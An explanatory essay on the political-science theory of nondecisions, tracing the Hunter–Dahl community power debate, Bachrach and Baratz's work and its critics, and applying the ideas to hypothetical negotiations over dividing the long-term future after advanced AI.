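# Nondecisions: how value systems can be kept off the agenda when the long-term future is divided

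## Why look for power in decisions that were never made?

In political science, a nondecision occurs when something stops a demand before it becomes a question for decision. The idea grew out of an argument in the 1950s and 1960s about who really ran American cities. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, complained that their colleagues studied only the decisions cities made and overlooked the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues. If advanced AI leads people to negotiate over who gets what in the long-term future, the same complaint could apply, because some moral or religious view may drop out before anyone votes on it.

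Suppose that such a negotiation has ended and a historian has the complete minutes. The view that humanity should leave most other star systems untouched appears nowhere in them. No delegate proposed it, so none voted against it or vetoed it. Perhaps nobody wanted it, or perhaps some people did but could not raise it because they had no seat, the rules left no place for such a proposal, or they expected that doing so would harm them. The minutes would be the same either way. Yet nobody has an obvious complaint in the first case, while in the second a whole outlook has lost without being considered.

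The agenda is the set of questions and options that a body takes up for decision. A value system is a moral, religious or political view about what the future should contain. Allocation talks are negotiations over who controls resources and decisions in the long-term future after advanced AI. A recorded exclusion is a refusal that leaves a trace, such as a vote, a veto or a written rule. A clause barring all claims on behalf of untouched star systems would be one example. In a silent exclusion, nobody makes the proposal, so there is no refusal to record. This would happen if a delegation tore up its draft after a conversation in the corridor.

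No talks on dividing the long-term future have taken place, so anything said about them has to draw on political theory, precedents in other settings and the behaviour of present AI systems. The theory starts with studies of two cities, Atlanta and New Haven.

### Reputations in Atlanta, decisions in New Haven

The argument began with Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953), a study of a "Regional City" that everyone knew was Atlanta. Hunter had run a neighbourhood club there until 1948, when he lost the job for letting former vice president Henry Wallace give a speech against segregation in the building. He returned as a sociology graduate student to find out where the city's policies came from. Domhoff, a sociologist who thinks Hunter was right, describes the method in *Atlanta*, a partisan account. Hunter collected 175 names of leaders from sources such as the Chamber of Commerce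 and the League of Women Voters. Fourteen people who knew the city well chose the most important, and he kept the 40 names with the most votes. He interviewed 27 of the 40, asking who the top leaders were, how well they knew the others on the list, and which two issues mattered most in the city. Sociologists came to call this the reputational method.

Most of the people at the top were owners, executives and lawyers of the biggest local businesses. Hunter described overlapping crowds within the downtown business community rather than a single pyramid, with the bankers leading on one issue and the utility men on another.

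His account of how a policy came into being bears more directly on the puzzle of the minutes. An idea usually started among friends at lunch or in a social club. They tried it out on other crowds, and then perhaps in one of two private discussion groups, the "49 club" and the "101 club". Someone might plant a background story in the newspaper. Up to this point the men could still drop the idea, and they often did if they expected resistance from voluntary associations or the general public. Only what survived went to the Chamber of Commerce or a civic organisation, which proposed it formally. Anyone working from the public record would have met each policy when it was nearly finished, and would have found no trace of the ideas that died at lunch. (Some of that silence must have worked in the public's favour, since it was the public's likely resistance that killed them.)

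Political scientists objected that a reputation for power is different from power. Robert Dahl of Yale, the sharpest of these critics, complained in 1958 that neither Hunter nor C. Wright Mills, who had argued that an elite ran the whole country, had seriously tried to test the claim on a range of specific cases (quoted on Who Rules America?'s page on *power structure research*). Dahl wanted to see who got their way when people disagreed.

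He had already supplied a definition. Power, wrote Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), is a relation between people. The more A can make B do things "that B would not otherwise do", the more power A has over B. A man on a street corner who commands the traffic to keep right has no power over it, because the drivers would keep right anyway. A policeman who sends the same drivers down a side street does have power over them. Dahl then turned the idea into a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ the probability of the same response if A does not act. The amount of A's power over B, for that action and that response, is

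M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example a student has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the teacher threatens to fail the student for not reading it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. When the two probabilities are equal, M is zero and no power relation exists. Dahl added that A's action must come before B's response, and that A and B must be connected in some way. He thought the first condition mattered a great deal in practice. For example, an investigator might see every official obey a company president's policies at once, then discover that the head of the sales department had suggested each policy beforehand.

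Under this definition, the response can be silence, and no vote or open quarrel is needed. Suppose a small delegation at the allocation talks would keep its proposal to itself with probability 0.2 if left alone, and with probability 0.9 after a larger delegation hints that it will withdraw its aid. By Dahl's arithmetic, the larger delegation has power of 0.7 over the smaller one's silence. Evidence of this power is hard to find, because the minutes contain neither the hint nor the probability of silence without it. Dahl conceded that his formal definition presupposed observations that "may not always or even frequently be possible", and that researchers would need working substitutes.

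Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, provided the substitute that became famous. Dahl asked who governs in a city where nearly every adult may vote but wealth, knowledge and access to officials are very unequal. In 1957 the city's fifty largest property owners, most of them corporations, held nearly a third of the assessed value of its real property. Dahl examined decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' nominations for office. He counted a person as having direct influence on a decision if they successfully initiated or vetoed a policy proposal.

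By that measure, only a few people had much direct influence, but they were largely different people in each area. Someone with one resource, such as money, might lack others, such as popularity with voters or social standing. Dahl called this pattern "dispersed inequalities" and contrasted it with New Haven before 1840, when one small elite held the wealth, the education and the public offices. Pluralism is the view that power in a democracy is spread in this way among many groups, none of which can control everything.

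The pluralist result came partly from the city and partly from Dahl's method. A proposal had to exist before Dahl could credit anyone with initiating or vetoing it, so a demand that nobody brought forward added nothing to anyone's score. Studying separate policy areas also made him likely to find specialists, since a school official will tend to win more fights over schools than over party nominations. Bachrach and Baratz made a related point against an older definition that measured power by participation in decisions. A researcher who looks only at decisions, and ascribes some power to everyone who takes part, however slightly, is bound to find that power is widely dispersed.

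Dahl considered whether a hidden elite might be at work in New Haven. He rejected the idea partly because he and his colleagues had interviewed fifty prominent citizens, and none had hinted at such a group. In other cities, he noted, scholars and journalists had found the supposed secret rulers without much trouble. This is a fair argument against a cabal but a weaker one against silent exclusion. The fifty had taken part extensively in the city's decisions, so the sample left out residents whose grievances never reached a decision.

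The pluralists also had an answer to the puzzle of the minutes, and it deserves some weight. Dahl wrote that most citizens of New Haven had little direct influence but a moderate amount of indirect influence, because elected leaders constantly kept voters' real or imagined preferences in mind. *Community Power Studies*, an encyclopedia article on the dispute, lists this idea among the pluralists' central claims and describes rival politicians seeking votes among citizens who can mobilise when something threatens their interests. On this view, some politician would have taken up a demand that many people cared about, so if none did, probably few people cared. That inference depends on competitive elections, though, and allocation talks between governments or companies might involve none. It was uncertain even in New Haven, because leaders "also shape preferences", as Dahl himself pointed out.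 He thought the resulting ambiguity was probably impossible to resolve by direct evidence at the time.

Dahl's critics have sometimes written as if he overlooked all of this. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, argues that they confused his concept of power with one way of measuring it. Initiating and vetoing proposals was only one of six working measures in the New Haven book, and Baldwin notes that even Steven Lukes, the best known of the later critics, accepted in 2015 that the 1957 concept covers control of the agenda. That seems right, and it narrows the disagreement, because Dahl's definition can cover a proposal that nobody makes, even though a count of successful proposals and vetoes would miss it.

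Later research did not settle which city was typical. According to Domhoff, M. Kent Jennings's pluralist replication in Atlanta, published in 1964, found 23 of the top 27 names from Hunter's study, and Clarence Stone's work on the city's urban renewal also supported Hunter. In *Through A Glass Darkly*, Stone and Whelan (2009) judge that Dahl's New Haven findings gave quite limited support to a complicated theory, which assumed that the outcomes of decisions indicate power. They also warn researchers against relying on paper trails, since much of local politics runs on tacit understandings that formal sources barely document. *Community Power Studies* suggests why the two camps failed to address each other's arguments for a quarter of a century. Pluralists could show that no small elite was in control, while their critics could show that poorer residents had little voice. Both findings can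 be true of the same city, because influence may be widely spread among those who take part in decisions while other residents are excluded.

### Issues without an arena

E. E. Schattschneider, a political scientist at Wesleyan University, argued that institutions help select which conflicts become significant. In his best-known statement of this, in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), he wrote that some issues are organised into politics while others are organised out. He had already made the core of the argument in his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957). There he observed that any modern society contains billions of potential conflicts, of which only a few ever become significant. Every form of political organisation favours the exploitation of some conflicts and the suppression of others, he said, "because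 organization is the mobilization of bias". He meant that an organisation's values, rules and procedures favour some issues and groups over others. He compared institutions to the rules of football, which permit some kinds of violence and penalise the rest.

He thought the surest way to check a conflict was to provide no arena for it, or no public agency with power to do anything about it. His example was the frustration of life in large metropolitan areas, which rarely led to government action because "the institutions for action do not exist". Suppose that traffic from a dozen towns chokes the same river crossing. Residents complain to their town councils, and each council truthfully answers that it has no power over the crossing. No council votes the demand down. After a few years people stop asking, and a researcher who reads the minutes of all twelve councils finds no dispute about the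 crossing.

Schattschneider described another way an issue can vanish, which does not require a gap in the institutions. Conflicts compete for attention and loyalty, and the more intense ones push the less intense aside. The greatest danger to a cause is therefore usually a bigger, unrelated conflict that draws away its public, rather than a direct attack by its opponents. This can happen without anyone intending it, but whoever can decide what the conflict will be about has a great advantage. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

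Schattschneider did not think any institution could be equally open to every conflict, because institutions exist to discriminate among conflicts. An empty record may therefore reflect unavoidable bias in the agenda, which does not in itself prove wrongdoing. One can still ask whom a particular institution's bias favours. On American interest groups, MDWiki's article *Elmer Eric Schattschneider* quotes his verdict that the "business or upper-class bias of the pressure system shows up everywhere". It also reports his finding that participants in interest groups differed from nonparticipants more than voters differed from nonvoters.

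Hunter's interviews seem to include an example of this. When he asked the top leaders of Atlanta for the two main issues before the community, 23 of 26 named a downtown business association's plan for growth, and nine named a plan to move traffic in and out of the city faster. No other issue got more than four mentions. He also interviewed 34 leaders of the black community, whose main issues were better schools and better housing. These leaders had no ordinary way to put their issues forward. According to Bunk's *The Atlanta Way*, they were shut out of formal planning, and white politicians who needed black votes dealt with them only through informal negotiation. A planning body that excluded them could sit for years without hearing a motion on black housing, and its minutes would then contain no sign that black residents wanted better housing.

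Hunter asked the leaders he studied what the issues were, but not what they had refused to discuss, so the two lists cannot show that anybody blocked schools or housing. They do rule out the innocent explanation that nobody wanted them, but only because he also asked people outside the leadership group.

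## How do issues get stopped before a decision, according to Bachrach and Baratz?

Peter Bachrach, a political scientist, and Morton Baratz, an economist, taught a joint seminar on power at Bryn Mawr College. Their first article, *Two Faces of Power* (1962), grew out of that seminar. They thought that Hunter's side and Dahl's side had each chosen a method that settled its conclusions in advance. They argued that power has two faces. People use the first when they openly take part in a decision and prevail. They use the second when they work to maintain the values and procedures that keep certain issues out of public life. This work is sometimes visible, as when members of Congress fight over cloture, the vote that ends a debate, but it works best when nobody can connect it with a particular decision.

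Their main illustration came from New Haven, Dahl's own city, where Mayor Richard Lee had a Citizens Action Commission of prominent people to support urban renewal. The commission never initiated or vetoed a proposal, and Dahl took this as evidence that it had almost no power. Yet Dahl also wrote that Lee was "particularly skillful in estimating" what its members would support or reject. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might just as well have been so strong that the mayor never risked a proposal it would dislike. They added that people can dominate a city without knowing it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them.

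The commission's empty record fits either reading, so we need other evidence to choose between them. Wolfinger (1971) supplied some in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, a hostile review of the whole idea. He had watched Lee closely and found him constantly concerned with the next election. By the early 1960s the commission had a reputation in New Haven for being under the mayor's control. The renewal programme was also huge. In 1966 it scored $790.25 per resident on a measure based on federal grants, against a mean of $53.51 for all cities. A mayor who got that much built does not seem to have been intimidated, although the businessmen may have wanted renewal and saved their resistance for other issues.

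Taxes are the obvious candidate for such an issue. Dahl had written that the city's richest businessmen mainly wanted to prevent tax increases, and that mayors reassured them by appointing businessmen to the Board of Finance. Bachrach and Baratz complained that he never looked at the board's decisions or their effects on the schools. A school official who knew that the board would refuse a larger budget might not bother to draft one.

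### A sentry and three intruders

Whether the board had power over that official depends on how power is defined, and Bachrach and Baratz spend most of their 1963 article trying to define it. They imagine an armed sentry who threatens to shoot a man in uniform unless he halts. The man halts. If he did so because he feared being shot, the sentry exercised power. But if he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, and would have stopped for an unarmed one too, the sentry had authority over him and no power. The sentry would score high on Dahl's formula in both cases, because the order changed what the man did.

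Another man ignores the order and tries to smash through the gate, and the sentry shoots him dead. Their values clearly conflicted, but the man did not comply, so the sentry used force rather than power. Having to shoot is a kind of defeat for someone who hoped the threat would be enough.

The last intruder wants to die but cannot bring himself to commit suicide, so he walks on and lets the sentry kill him. Bachrach and Baratz conclude that the dead man was the one with power, and explain in a note that he had threatened the sentry with dishonour and prison for failing to do his duty. This fits badly with their own requirement that the person under threat must understand what the other wants, because the sentry does not know he is helping with a suicide. By their definitions, the case looks more like manipulation, in which people comply without recognising where a demand comes from or exactly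 what it is.

Bachrach and Baratz set three conditions for A to have power over B. The two must be in conflict over values or over what to do, B must comply, and B must do so for fear that A will take away something B values more than what defiance would gain. Having a gun, money or high office is therefore not enough. A sentry who shouts at a deaf man has no power over him at that moment. A president who threatens to campaign against a congressman has no power over him if the congressman thinks the attack will win him votes. Threats of injury failed against Black protesters at Southern sit-ins because they cared more about the righteousness of their cause, and against Indians who sat on railway tracks to defy the British because they judged, correctly, that the trains would not run them over.

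Influence is different because A changes B's course of action without any threat of severe loss, open or tacit. It can be hard to tell whether such a threat is involved. A young man may obey his rich uncle because he admires wealth or because he wants the inheritance, and he may not know which.

Bachrach and Baratz applied these terms to groups of white residents in an imagined Southern town that has decided to obey a federal court's desegregation order. The table compares these groups with a delegate at the allocation talks who never makes a proposal.

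| Relation | What produces the behaviour | In the Southern town | At the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Fear of a severe loss | Officials fear prosecution for contempt of court, and businessmen fear a boycott | The delegate fears losing aid |
| Authority | The demand seems reasonable by the person's own values | Moderates accept the ruling, or at least the court's right to make it | The delegate thinks the agenda rule is fair |
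| Influence | Regard for other people, with no threat | Some residents follow the townspeople they most respect | The delegate follows an admired ally |
| Manipulation | The person does not notice the demand | Most residents conform without realising that they have changed sides | The delegate mistakes a short list of options for the full range |
| Force | The other side acts without the person's compliance | A defiant official goes to jail | Guards keep the delegate out of the building |

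The minutes would be the same for all five delegates, even though a delegate who fears losing the aid has given in to someone and one who thinks the agenda rule is fair has not.

When an issue goes unraised, the two sides may also have different reasons for what they do. Suppose a large delegation threatens to withdraw aid from a small one to keep it quiet, but the small one would have kept quiet anyway because it respects the rule. On Bachrach and Baratz's account, the large delegation sought to use power but in fact exercised authority. A researcher therefore has to examine each side's reasons separately. Bachrach and Baratz denied that this requires mind-reading, since courts regularly infer intentions from actions.

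### Grievances that never become issues

Only the last two pages of the 1963 article deal with nondecisions. Bachrach and Baratz wrote that a nondecision-making situation exists when something effectively prevents certain grievances "from developing into full-fledged issues which call for decisions". They listed four things that can do this, alone or together: a community's dominant values, its accepted rules, the power relations between its groups, and the instruments of force.

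Bachrach and Baratz distinguished a nondecision, in which the question never comes up for decision, from deciding not to act and from deciding not to decide. A council that votes to leave a slum as it is, or to postpone the matter until spring, has still considered the question. In a nondecision, nobody has to act at the time, because what Schattschneider called the mobilization of bias may be enough to hold the issue back.

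The theory involves a latent issue, meaning a grievance or demand that exists but has not become a public question, and the bias that works against it. Bachrach and Baratz argued that a researcher can look for both, even if the nondecision itself is invisible. However, the grievance has to exist already. Lukes later objected that power can stop people from forming a grievance, and in the notes to *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975) Bachrach and Baratz granted that their idea of interests was probably too narrow.

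Their example was Springdale, a small town that Vidich and Bensman had described in *Small Town in Mass Society* (1958). The school administrators there had basic grievances. They also knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that most of its leaders were not professional people, and that by tradition it settled every question by unanimous vote, which meant a single opponent could stop a proposal. The administrators kept their grievances to themselves. Bachrach and Baratz admitted that keeping quiet was a decision, but nobody else had made any decision about what the administrators wanted.

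The schoolmen's silence is a case of anticipated reactions, in which people hold back or trim a demand because of how they expect others to respond. The political scientist Carl Friedrich had formulated this rule. In their 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz warn that it can mislead anyone who measures power by counting victories. A president who sends Congress only the bills it will like may see every one of them pass, but that does not give him power over Congress.

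Springdale doesn't quite fit the strict definition of power, because nobody there seems to have threatened the schoolmen over these grievances. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the town's leaders "could, would, and often did" use authority, power and influence against people like the schoolmen, and that the schoolmen knew it. Earlier uses of power made a fresh threat unnecessary. To confirm this, an investigator would need to look back some years at what happened to the last person in Springdale who spoke up.

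Powerful people can also hold back because they expect a reaction. Wolfinger re-examined the Springdale study and found that the village board gave way when a civic club gathered enough support for a measure, because board members feared the club would otherwise run candidates against them. He also cites a study of Seattle in which most of the leading businessmen favoured a right-to-work law, which restricts compulsory union membership, but were afraid to support it in public. The measure lost. Silence is therefore poor evidence of who dominates whom unless we know what reaction the silent party expected, and from whom.

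The expectation can also be wrong. In a note on what they call misanticipated reactions, Bachrach and Baratz describe a person who grudgingly does what he thinks another wants, then discovers that he misread the other's wishes or that the other never meant to punish him. A delegation might withhold a proposal for years that the other delegations would have readily accepted. Its value system would still be absent from the agenda, though no other delegation had tried to exclude it.

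### Four ways to stop a demand

By the time Bachrach and Baratz published *Power and Poverty* (1970), they had changed their definition of a nondecision. Under the 1963 definition, a nondecision could occur without anyone doing anything in particular. In the book, as Wolfinger quotes it, a nondecision is any decision by which people suppress or thwart a "latent or manifest challenge" to their own values or interests. This gave researchers an act to look for, which partly answered the complaint that nobody can observe a non-event.

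Wolfinger objected that, by this wording, officials commit a nondecision every time they win. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, made the opposite objection, that the definition leaves out bias that works against the decision-makers themselves. Both criticisms seem right. A council that debates a motion and votes it down has thwarted a manifest challenge, but this is an ordinary defeat, recorded in the minutes. The 1963 sense, in which the demand never becomes a question for decision, is the one that matters for silent exclusion.

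The book also defined Schattschneider's phrase more precisely. In a passage that Lukes quotes in *Power* (2021), the bias has to "operate systematically and consistently" to benefit some people at the expense of others. Those who defend the status quo are usually a minority. They count as having power to the extent that they create or strengthen barriers to airing conflicts publicly, knowingly or not.

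The book set out four means of stopping a demand, of which force is the most direct. In June 1964, for example, Ku Klux Klansmen in Mississippi murdered three civil rights workers during a campaign to register black voters. Bachrach and Baratz had observed in 1963 that using force in one situation makes threats more credible in others, so it also deters people who are only thinking about making a demand.

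The next means is to threaten or reward the people who might raise an issue. A landlord can tell a tenant that she will lose her lease if she petitions. Rewards run out, since a president who trades government jobs for votes in Congress has fewer jobs left for the next vote. Co-optation is a kind of reward that uses fewer resources. An institution gives its critic a position inside it, and the critic has less reason to attack from outside. A city might offer the leader of a tenants' movement a seat on its housing committee. The seat may do the tenants some good, so co-optation can be hard to tell from a real concession. To tell them apart, one would have to find out whether the tenants' original demand reached anyone with the authority to grant it.

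A demand can also fail because someone invokes a norm or rule that people already accept. Senator Joseph McCarthy posed as the chief defender of national security just when security had become the country's dominant value. Bachrach and Baratz recalled that, for a time, he stifled nearly all opposition to him. Arguing against him looked disloyal. Procedures can have the same effect less visibly. According to Wolfinger, the book's examples included the Rules Committee of the House of Representatives, which could keep a bill from reaching the floor, and the seniority system, which gave committee chairs to the longest-serving members.

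If no existing rule blocks an issue, the defenders of an arrangement can add one. For example, allocation talks might accept proposals from any delegation, and the organisers might hear that one delegation will ask for most star systems to be left untouched. They could then announce that every proposal must include a plan for using the resources it covers. The rule would apply to everyone and name no value system, but a delegation that wants nobody to use the resources would have no plan to submit, so its proposal would never get onto the agenda. The record would include the rule but might not explain why the organisers added it.

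An issue can also miss the agenda without anyone working against it. Jordan-Zachery (2018), in *Nondecision-Making*, notes that agendas have limited space, and some issues lose the competition for it. An organiser who cuts forty proposals to ten may not dislike any of the thirty left out.

### Baltimore

Critics accepted that the idea was interesting but doubted that anyone could use it in research. To show that it could be used, Bachrach and Baratz studied how Baltimore's campaign against poverty was connected to the city's politics. They were most interested in the demands of poor black residents of the inner city. One appendix to *Power and Poverty*, by Baratz, follows the city's Community Action Program, the local arm of the federal war on poverty, from 1965 to 1967.

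Wolfinger lists several of the nondecisions that Bachrach and Baratz reported. One was appointing conservatives to the city's boards and commissions. People with a grievance would then face a board that was unlikely to take it up, and some would not bother to go. Another was creating liberal majorities on the city's task forces. It is less obvious how this would stop an issue, but presumably a sympathetic task force could keep a demand under study and discussion while somebody else made the decisions.

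In the third example, Baltimore's leading business association supported racial integration, and Bachrach and Baratz wrote that its "warm support" "amounted to a nondecision". They reasoned that the support helped to maintain the split between "bourgeois" blacks and the militants, which left the militants with less political leverage. Jordan-Zachery gives a general form of this indirect power. A gets B to do something, and as a result C is unlikely to get B to do something else, although A and C never confront each other. In Baltimore, A would be the business association, B the middle-class black leaders and C the militants.

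That could well be what happened, but the two groups of black leaders may have disagreed for reasons of their own and split whatever the businessmen did. The theory requires that the militants' demands would have got further without the association's support, even if the association didn't intend this effect, and that claim needs evidence. The whole list raises a similar problem. If conservative boards and liberal task forces can both be nondecisions, researchers can tell very little from a committee's make-up and have to show which demand each one stopped.

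The book offered little evidence on this. Bachrach and Baratz had surveyed a sample of Baltimore's residents, but Wolfinger found that they hardly used the results. He also could not find any account of who received the city's benefits and who bore its burdens, although they had told other researchers to collect this information. Debnam called the Baltimore report "sketchy". It is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it.

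While Bachrach and Baratz were doing their fieldwork, long-hidden tensions in the city surfaced and led to the major riot of April 1968. After that, leaders of the inner city's black residents were in open political conflict with the white elite, and officials had to respond to grievances, now public, that they had once been able to deflect. The riot is stronger evidence on one point, because it makes it very hard to argue that poor black residents had been quiet earlier because they were content. It doesn't show which of the appointments or task forces, if any, had kept them quiet, and its timing owed much to the assassination of Martin Luther King, which happened outside the city.

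### When a bias needs defending

Bachrach and Baratz had described this kind of change in 1963, with black demands in the South in mind. They wrote that once a submerged issue surfaces, others will probably use the mobilization of bias "directly and consciously" against the people who want redress. Rules that used to work unnoticed are then used openly in a public dispute. They held that this necessarily endangers the old bias.

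They did not explain why, but their account of authority suggests a reason. Following Friedrich, they thought that a command has authority when the listener believes that someone could give good reasons for it, even if nobody does. A householder lets a policeman in on the assumption that he has some justification. If he turns out to have none, the householder may still comply out of fear, but authority has then turned into power. Similarly, people follow an old rule of procedure for years because they assume it has a purpose. When somebody finally objects, its defenders have to explain that purpose, and anyone who finds the explanation poor will obey only under threat.

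Threats are a weaker foundation. Bachrach and Baratz noted that threats lose credibility if nobody ever carries them out, but that carrying them out can make matters worse. When the Nazis killed civilian hostages to pacify occupied countries, resistance stiffened. They also recognised that punishing one person can deter others and restore the punisher's power, so carrying out a threat does not necessarily weaken whoever made it. Some rules survive a public challenge, and a rule with good reasons behind it may gain support from one.

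The danger still gives people who benefit from a weak rule a motive to avoid a fight over it. Suppose a delegation at the allocation talks proposes leaving most star systems untouched, and the chair rules the proposal out of order. The chair will have to cite a rule and defend it if challenged, and the minutes will record both the proposal and the refusal. A chair who doubts that the rule can be defended has good reason to speak to the delegation before it makes the proposal.

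## How can anyone prove that an issue was kept out?

Anyone who suspects that a chair privately talked a delegation out of a proposal has to explain why something did not happen. Several political scientists of the 1960s and 1970s doubted that anyone could do this honestly. Unless their doubts can be answered, a historian could claim that any issue was suppressed in any negotiation.

### Too many things that did not happen

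Nelson Polsby, a political scientist on Dahl's side of the dispute, pointed out in *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963) that every event has infinitely many alternatives that did not occur (Lukes reprints the passage). The minutes of the imagined allocation talks contain no proposal to leave most star systems untouched, but they also contain no proposal to paint Mars blue. A historian who singles out the missing proposal about star systems and calls its absence suppression may be telling us only what the historian cares about.

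Polsby thought researchers could fairly study some non-events, namely outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get. If those people pursued their goals openly, Dahl's method in New Haven had a reasonable chance of detecting their efforts. But Polsby objected to outside observers choosing outcomes that the residents did not think important.

Polsby's rule is a good one, but it covers cases that his method can't find. The unspoken grievances of Springdale's school administrators seem to count under the rule, but a study of the town's decisions would miss them.

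Wolfinger thought that choosing a subject was only the first difficulty. Research on nondecisions, he wrote, rested on unrealistic assumptions about political life and needed data that were hard or impossible to get. Even the available data would not support sensible conclusions about who has power. This last objection is the most damaging. Suppose our theory is that tenants in damp flats will petition the council if left to themselves, and in one city they do not. Either somebody used power to stop them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger argued that we cannot tell which.

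The theory could easily be wrong. Wolfinger cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that any individual can rationally stay out of a collective effort, because one more participant is so unlikely to change the result. All the tenants might want dry walls, fear nobody, and still stay at home.

*Power and Poverty* argues that asking the people involved whether an issue was kept out would be of little use, because they might be unaware of what had happened, want to hide it, or be preoccupied with their defeat. This is surely true of some witnesses, but a researcher who discounts every denial in advance leaves witnesses no way to show that the claim is wrong.

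Merelman (1968), in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, argued that the theory as a whole could not be refuted, and cited Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Under the theory, if businessmen win an open fight, they have power. If nobody fights them, they must have suppressed the fight, and if residents say they are content, their consensus must be false. No observation could then count against the claim that businessmen have power. Merelman also thought that activists and federal officials seemed unlikely to stay silent about issues for ever, because activists tend to be more ideological than their followers and federal officials tend to see themselves as idealists with a mission.

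Debnam had a different complaint, that Bachrach and Baratz had used one name for two things. Sometimes a person covertly stops an issue, and sometimes a community's rules or values work against it without anyone necessarily intending the result. Debnam held that a community's inaction is a matter of power if a researcher can show that it was intentional. He also argued that studying nondecisions requires nothing beyond the ordinary study of decisions. When a chair takes a delegate aside, for example, the chair has decided to do something, and a researcher with good access could study that decision like any other.

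The distinction is real and matters a great deal for assigning blame, but Debnam's conclusion seems too quick. A researcher who works backwards from the proposals that reached the agenda will never find a conversation about one that didn't. Somebody has to suspect that an issue is missing before looking for the decision that removed it.

### What a researcher would have to show

In the preface to *Power and Poverty*, Bachrach and Baratz called this criticism basically well taken, though they insisted that nondecisions are anything but non-events. In 1963 they had answered that a researcher can observe both the latent issue and the bias against it, but they gave no way to show that the bias kept the issue from being raised. A town may have unhappy teachers and a tradition of unanimous votes, but the teachers may be quiet for a reason unrelated to that tradition.

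Frey partly supplied the connection in *Comment* (1971), a reply to Wolfinger. He divided the research into two phases. The researcher first establishes that someone should be expected to try to influence the matter, then looks for what prevented the attempt. For the first phase, Frey drew on Andrew McFarland's suggestion that researchers either state their assumptions about all human behaviour openly or compare cases.

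Comparing cities seems more promising. If tenants in a neighbouring city with the same damp and the same rents petitioned their council, we have some reason to expect a petition in the city being studied too. The researcher can then look for a difference between the cities, such as landlords who evict people for complaining. This weakens Wolfinger's dilemma, because the researcher can use the neighbouring city to test the theory about tenants separately from the accusation against the landlords. It does not remove the dilemma, since the cities may differ in some way that nobody has noticed.

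Frey found that *Power and Poverty* defines nondecisions inconsistently, which affects what researchers have to prove in the second phase. The definition Wolfinger attacked covers only successful suppression, but another passage calls a nondecision an attempt to keep an issue from reaching the point of decision. Attempts can fail, or can be aimed at people who had already given up. A memo in which a landlord plans to frighten the tenants is therefore evidence of what the landlord wanted, but the researcher still has to find out whether any tenant was frightened.

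In *Rejoinder to Frey's “Comment”* (1971), Wolfinger agreed that analysts who attend only to overt conflict miss many exercises of power, and he praised Frey for separating the idea of nondecisions from its ideological setting. He added that no researcher he knew of had ever disputed the point about overt conflict, since one of Dahl's measures in New Haven counted proposals that passed without opposition. This was a small concession, because that measure still covered only issues that someone had proposed. Wolfinger still found Bachrach and Baratz's research procedures unsatisfactory, and Frey agreed.

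Lukes replied to the pluralists that it may be difficult or even impossible to show that someone exercised power in a given case, but it does not follow that nobody did. He also argued that the pluralists faced a version of the same problem, because any claim that A has power over B implies a counterfactual about what B would have done otherwise. In an open conflict, we know what the losing side wanted, so we can infer what it would have done. When B has stayed silent, the researcher has to find other grounds for the counterfactual, and must also identify how A prevented B from acting.

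Even a researcher who finds the means by which an issue was kept out can go wrong if more than one was at work. Suppose that two large delegations each hint that they will withdraw aid from a small one. The small delegation would keep silent with probability 0.2 if neither hinted and 0.9 if one or both did, so removing one hint would leave the probability at 0.9. By Dahl's formula, each large delegation then has power of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 over the small one's silence, although together they have power of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A researcher who examined each large delegation separately would wrongly conclude that neither had power. Lukes says that in such cases both exercise power in an "operative" sense, even though neither makes a difference to the result.

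The earlier someone stops a demand, the less evidence there tends to be. ProfWork's *Bias In Agenda-Setting*, a teaching page on public policy, quotes a longer version of the 1970 definition, in which people can suffocate a demand before anyone voices it, keep it covert, kill it before it reaches the body that could decide on it, or, failing all that, maim it while officials are carrying out the policy. Officials who ruin a policy in this last way tend to leave budgets and memos. A demand that nobody voiced may survive only in a private note or in someone's memory, so the case for suppression has to rely more on comparison.

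Bachrach and Baratz made a bolder claim in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, their 1975 answer to Debnam. They wrote that in a reasonably stable political system, the people who mainly exercise power are those who shape or reinforce the underlying norms, precedents, myths, institutions and procedures, not those who make decisions or decide agendas. The study of decisions treats these things as given, so it cannot replace the study of nondecisions.

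That answers Debnam's claim that the older method is enough, but it also makes the burden of proof heavier, because a norm may have formed over decades and thousands of people may have contributed to it. Bachrach and Baratz rightly called the idea an assumption. It is a reason to investigate where the rules came from, but not a reason to believe, before looking, that anybody shaped a particular rule to keep a particular issue out.

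### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) was a serious attempt to do the research that the critics called impractical. Lukes discusses it at length as a good example of how to do such research. Crenson wanted to know why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. He first showed that pollution levels and the kinds of people who lived in each city did not fully explain the differences between cities. He then compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally polluted air. East Chicago acted to clear its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

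U.S. Steel had built Gary and still dominated it, and the city had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party organisation. Crenson argued that for a long time U.S. Steel's reputation kept anyone in Gary from raising the issue, because people anticipated how the company would react. Later some activists did raise it, but for years they got nowhere. One recalled that the company's executives would agree that air pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head". The company never took a clear stand, and the activist thought an open fight might at least have achieved something.

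The issue eventually emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to act. Even then, according to Crenson, U.S. Steel influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on it. A researcher who scored participants by their successful proposals and vetoes would have given the company a zero. The Citizens Action Commission in New Haven would have scored similarly, but Crenson could compare Gary with East Chicago, which made it harder to believe that U.S. Steel's score reflected a lack of influence.

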